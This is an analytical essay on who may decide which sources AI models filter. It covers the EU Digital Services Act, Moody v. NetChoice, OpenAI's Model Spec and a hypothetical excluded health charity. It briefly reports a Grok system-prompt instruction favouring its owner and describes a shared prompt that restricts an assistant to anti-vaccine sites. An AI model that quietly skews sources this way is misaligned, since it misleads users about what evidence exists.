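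Publishers can detect an omission more easily than readers can, because they know what they have published and can ask an assistant about it repeatedly and count the citations. Large outlets can also complain to regulators, as Newsmax did over NewsGuard's ratings. Developers who respond only to complaints are likely to repeat Facebook's mistake of making exceptions for publishers that can cause trouble, while a small medical site they excluded by accident stays excluded.

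## Who may decide which sources an assistant filters

An assistant that cites four pages leaves out nearly everything else written on the subject, so it always applies somebody's standard, even if nobody wrote it down. Whether that standard is legitimate depends on whether the people affected, including publishers and readers, have good reason to accept both the standard and the body that applies it. The developer, an outside rater, a public body, a panel of users or the individual user could choose the standard.

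### Five candidates

The developer can act quickly and at every step from search to citation. xAI removed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump on the day it became widely known. Users who dislike a developer's choices can switch to another company's assistant, which will probably cite different outlets. But developers have a stake in the answers. The Grok instruction protected xAI's owner, and some developers pay certain publishers for their articles. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that advertisers across Europe will be able to buy space in ChatGPT. Competition does little to restrain such interests if users can't see which sources are missing.

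An outside rater scores a site before anyone asks the contested question, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to favor a particular answer. It can also publish its criteria and give the site a chance to respond first, as NewsGuard does. However, every assistant that buys the ratings also gets the rater's mistakes, and a score for a whole site is weak evidence about any one page. Regulators can also pressure a rater, as in NewsGuard's dispute with the Federal Trade Commission.

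The best argument for letting a public body decide is that it must act under a law and defend its decisions in court. RT could challenge the EU's ban before judges, whereas a site that a private assistant ignores usually has nobody to complain to. But many of the questions people ask assistants are about governments. A health ministry that chose the sources for vaccine answers could leave out criticism of its own vaccination programme, and the list might change after every election. A ministry can reduce this danger by paying for a service without controlling its answers, as Iceland's does, though it can always stop paying.

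A filter is supposed to serve its users, so a panel of them has some claim to speak for the rest. Requiring agreement between people with different views, as Community Notes does, would keep one side from controlling the panel but could also leave most sites unrated. And people who can spot a slanted headline may be unable to tell a good vaccine trial from a bad one.

Letting individual users decide is the easiest option to defend in principle, because adults already choose their own newspapers and one person's choice of sources for an assistant doesn't restrict anyone else's. But people often ask an assistant because they don't know which sources are sound, and they can't choose a source they have never heard of.

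The candidates can divide the work of writing the standard, applying it to a site and hearing complaints, and some of these objections apply to only one of those jobs. A ministry, for example, has an obvious conflict of interest in picking vaccine sources but much less of one in requiring every developer to hear appeals.

### What people accept

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier work had suggested that juries would do best because they are independent and represent the public. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they considered it more than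 who had made it.

This makes it less likely that a good procedure will end the arguments. It also makes approval a poor test of a procedure, since a developer could raise approval by dropping sites that most of its users dislike. But assistants differ from Facebook because their users rarely learn that a source was dropped. Participants in the experiment saw each decision, while an assistant's users usually have no outcome to agree or disagree with and can judge only the process, if the developer describes it.

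In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva et al., 2023), 2,564 Americans decided whether to remove posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccination, and whether to penalise the accounts behind them. Most participants preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech. They were more willing to act when the consequences were severe or the account had posted misinformation before. Republicans were less willing to act than Democrats on all four subjects, but the account holder's party made little difference.

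In the Florida State University survey, majorities of both parties accepted that platforms needn't promote every view. Demoting sources that repeatedly spread seriously harmful falsehoods would therefore probably get more support across parties than removing them.

These results are also hard to apply to contested content because Kozyreva and colleagues told participants what harm each post had caused. In a real dispute over a vaccine page, people disagree about whether the page is false and whether it harms anyone. The experiment measures how Americans weigh free speech against a known harm, but not whom they would trust to decide whether the harm exists.

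### The law in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for a demotion, and a court has already applied this rule to a hidden restriction. Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, discovered that X had made his account harder to find after he posted about the European Commission's advertising for a proposed law on child abuse material. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had broken the Act by failing to explain the restriction properly and by giving him no effective way to contact the company. The Act also requires online platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others.

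Neither rule clearly helps a website that an assistant finds on the open web. The duty to give reasons protects people who use a hosting service, such as someone posting on X. The Act's method for counting a search engine's users excludes the owners of indexed websites. A charity may therefore be entitled to an explanation when X demotes its posts, but not when ChatGPT leaves out its website. The rule on ranking criteria covers "online platforms", a separate legal category from search engines, so it is also doubtful whether that rule applies to an assistant.

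Other parts of the Act do now apply to assistants. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The company will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

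Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers, because the Act lists media pluralism among the things at risk. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the Act's data-access rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. Such research could show that ChatGPT neglects small health sites, but it would not give any one of them a right to be included again. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unsettled whether the same duties extend to answers ChatGPT writes without searching.

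Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, forbids the largest companies from ranking their own services above similar ones from competitors. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for doing so in search. The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, but part of its reasoning could matter for assistants. According to PPC Land, the Commission decided that a group of results drawn from a pre-selected pool doesn't count as search engine output, because a search engine in principle searches all websites. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine similarly. An assistant that answered only from an approved list of sources might therefore avoid the duties that ChatGPT is about to face, even though the assistant would filter far more strictly than ChatGPT does.

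### The law in the United States

American law protects whoever does the ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and a Florida law that protected politicians and news publishers. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts under its own content standards, because this is expression. The government may not interfere merely to create what it considers a better balance of views.

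Both state laws also required platforms to give users individual explanations, much as the EU does. The Court did not decide whether a state may require them.

A developer that writes down which sources its assistant should prefer looks much like the platforms in *Moody*. The position is less clear when the preference emerged in training without anyone choosing it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar problem in a separate opinion, asking whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. If it doesn't, a deliberate block list would have more constitutional protection than an accidental bias with the same effect.

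The government has more freedom when it is the customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. The order still allows partisan judgements that the user asks for or can readily see.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms that agencies must include whenever they buy a language model. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies must also review existing contracts, and quotes the requirement that models "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The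 Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) told its contracting staff how to apply the terms. The budget office's memo expires on 11 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

These terms don't apply to the chatbot a parent uses at home, although a developer may prefer to build one model for everybody. They also leave open the hardest decision, which is what information counts as reliable. Somebody has to decide that before a model can check whether "reliable information" on a vaccine is contradictory. If an official decided it for each contract, the government would in effect be choosing the sources, and a developer that wanted the contract would have a reason to guess what the official preferred.

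### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, asked them to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On disputed subjects, the models were to give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI prohibited steering users, which included selectively leaving out viewpoints.

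Proportionate attention is a better standard than equal time. It would give very little room to a page claiming that vaccines cause autism, but some to a documented rare side effect. However, a new safety finding may be well supported months before most doctors accept it, and the standard doesn't settle whether evidence or acceptance should count for more. It also doesn't explain what makes a source reliable.

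The 2025 rules also let companies that build products on OpenAI's models override the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know. The model was to keep such instructions private unless told otherwise. It was not supposed to mislead users by applying them quietly, except when the instructions were explicitly marked as confidential. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but a firm selling a health chatbot could apparently still have told it to ignore certain sites and not tell users. The rules were stricter for ChatGPT itself, where other companies' customisation was not to create omissions that would stop users from forming an informed opinion.

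OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains the default and that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model should not infer such a preference from a guess about what people want to hear, so it should not give a suspected vaccine sceptic a more sceptical set of sources. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged.

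Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgement than on rules, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, avoid false balance where the evidence is clear, and be sceptical of material from unreliable websites. xAI's July 2025 prompt, which included a line about biased media, was more specific about sources.

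A company's promise about how its model will behave is only useful if someone checks that it does. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released tests to measure how well they do. All these documents set out how a model should treat its user, but they don't give a publisher any way to find out that an assistant has excluded its site, or to object.

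### A health site dropped from vaccine answers

Suppose a small charity runs a website for parents about vaccines. Doctors check its articles, and its page on a rare heart inflammation after some Covid vaccines is clearer than the official one. But an article from 2021 overstated the risk, and the charity never corrected it. An outside rater lowers the site's score, and the developer of a popular assistant excludes every site below a cut-off, so the charity's site disappears from the assistant's answers about vaccines. The charity doesn't notice, because few of its visitors came from the assistant.

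Published criteria would let the charity discover that an uncorrected error was lowering its score. Journalists could also check whether the developer had applied the same cut-off to larger sites. If the developer promised only to use "reliable sources", neither would have specific criteria to check.

Manipulators can read the criteria too. A quarter of NewsGuard's points are for labelling advertisements and for disclosures such as the names of the owner and writers. A company selling a fake vaccine "detox" could do all of that without changing its claims. Accuracy is harder to fake, so a developer can limit this gaming by excluding any site that repeatedly publishes false claims, whatever its total score. The developer can also publish what counts against a site but keep secret the technical signals it uses to recognise networks of fake sites.

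**Notice to the source** would tell the charity that it had a problem. An assistant chooses pages for each question, so it would be impractical to notify the owner of every page it passes over. But a developer could notify a site's owner when it adds the site to a block list or when a rating puts the site below a cut-off. To be useful, the notice would have to name the article and the rule, since a charity with 500 pages can't guess which one caused the problem.

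Withholding notice of a block hurts the charity more than it hurts the operators of the Pravda network. The operators can find out which of their sites an assistant has blocked by asking it a few hundred questions and counting the citations, which the charity is much less likely to think of doing. This weakens the usual objection that notice warns propagandists to move to a new address. There is still a case for withholding notice from obvious fakes, and the Digital Services Act makes a similar exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

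The charity would get back in through an **appeal**. It could correct the 2021 article and ask someone who had no part in the first decision to look again. That person should be able to judge medical evidence. People in Pan and colleagues' experiment preferred expert panels, which suggests that the public would accept this. The reviewer should also not know how much trouble the publisher could cause, given how Facebook treated large publishers that complained.

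Appeals can let in many bad sites if most exclusions were correct. Suppose a developer has excluded 1,000 sites, 50 of them by mistake, and all of them appeal. If reviewers correctly reinstate 80% of the 50 and wrongly reinstate 5% of the other 950, they reinstate 40 good sites and about 48 bad ones. If every rejected site can appeal again and the error rates stay the same, the second round adds 8 good sites and about 45 bad ones. Unlimited appeals therefore favour the most persistent sites. A developer could allow a second appeal only when the site has corrected something or has new evidence, a condition the charity could easily meet.

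**User control** might be a setting that admits low-rated sites, or a list of the sources the filter removed. It would help a parent who already knew the charity and wondered why it was missing. Other parents would probably leave the setting alone, as nearly all Nextdoor users did when given the option to reveal hidden comments, so the default would still determine what most people read.

Other people can also exploit a user's control over sources. An anti-vaccine group could circulate a prompt telling the assistant to use only the group's websites, much as people have shared links to Google searches restricted to Natural News. Someone who pasted in the prompt might not realise what it did, and a screenshot of the answer would look like the assistant's normal output. The assistant could reduce the harm by stating in the answer that the user's instructions had limited its sources.

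If the charity had never been on a block list, its page might instead be missing because it ranked low in search or because the charity's web host blocked AI crawlers by default. Nobody would then have a decision to announce or reverse. The charity would need figures showing how often the assistant found, opened and cited its pages, and on most services only the developer and its search provider could supply them.
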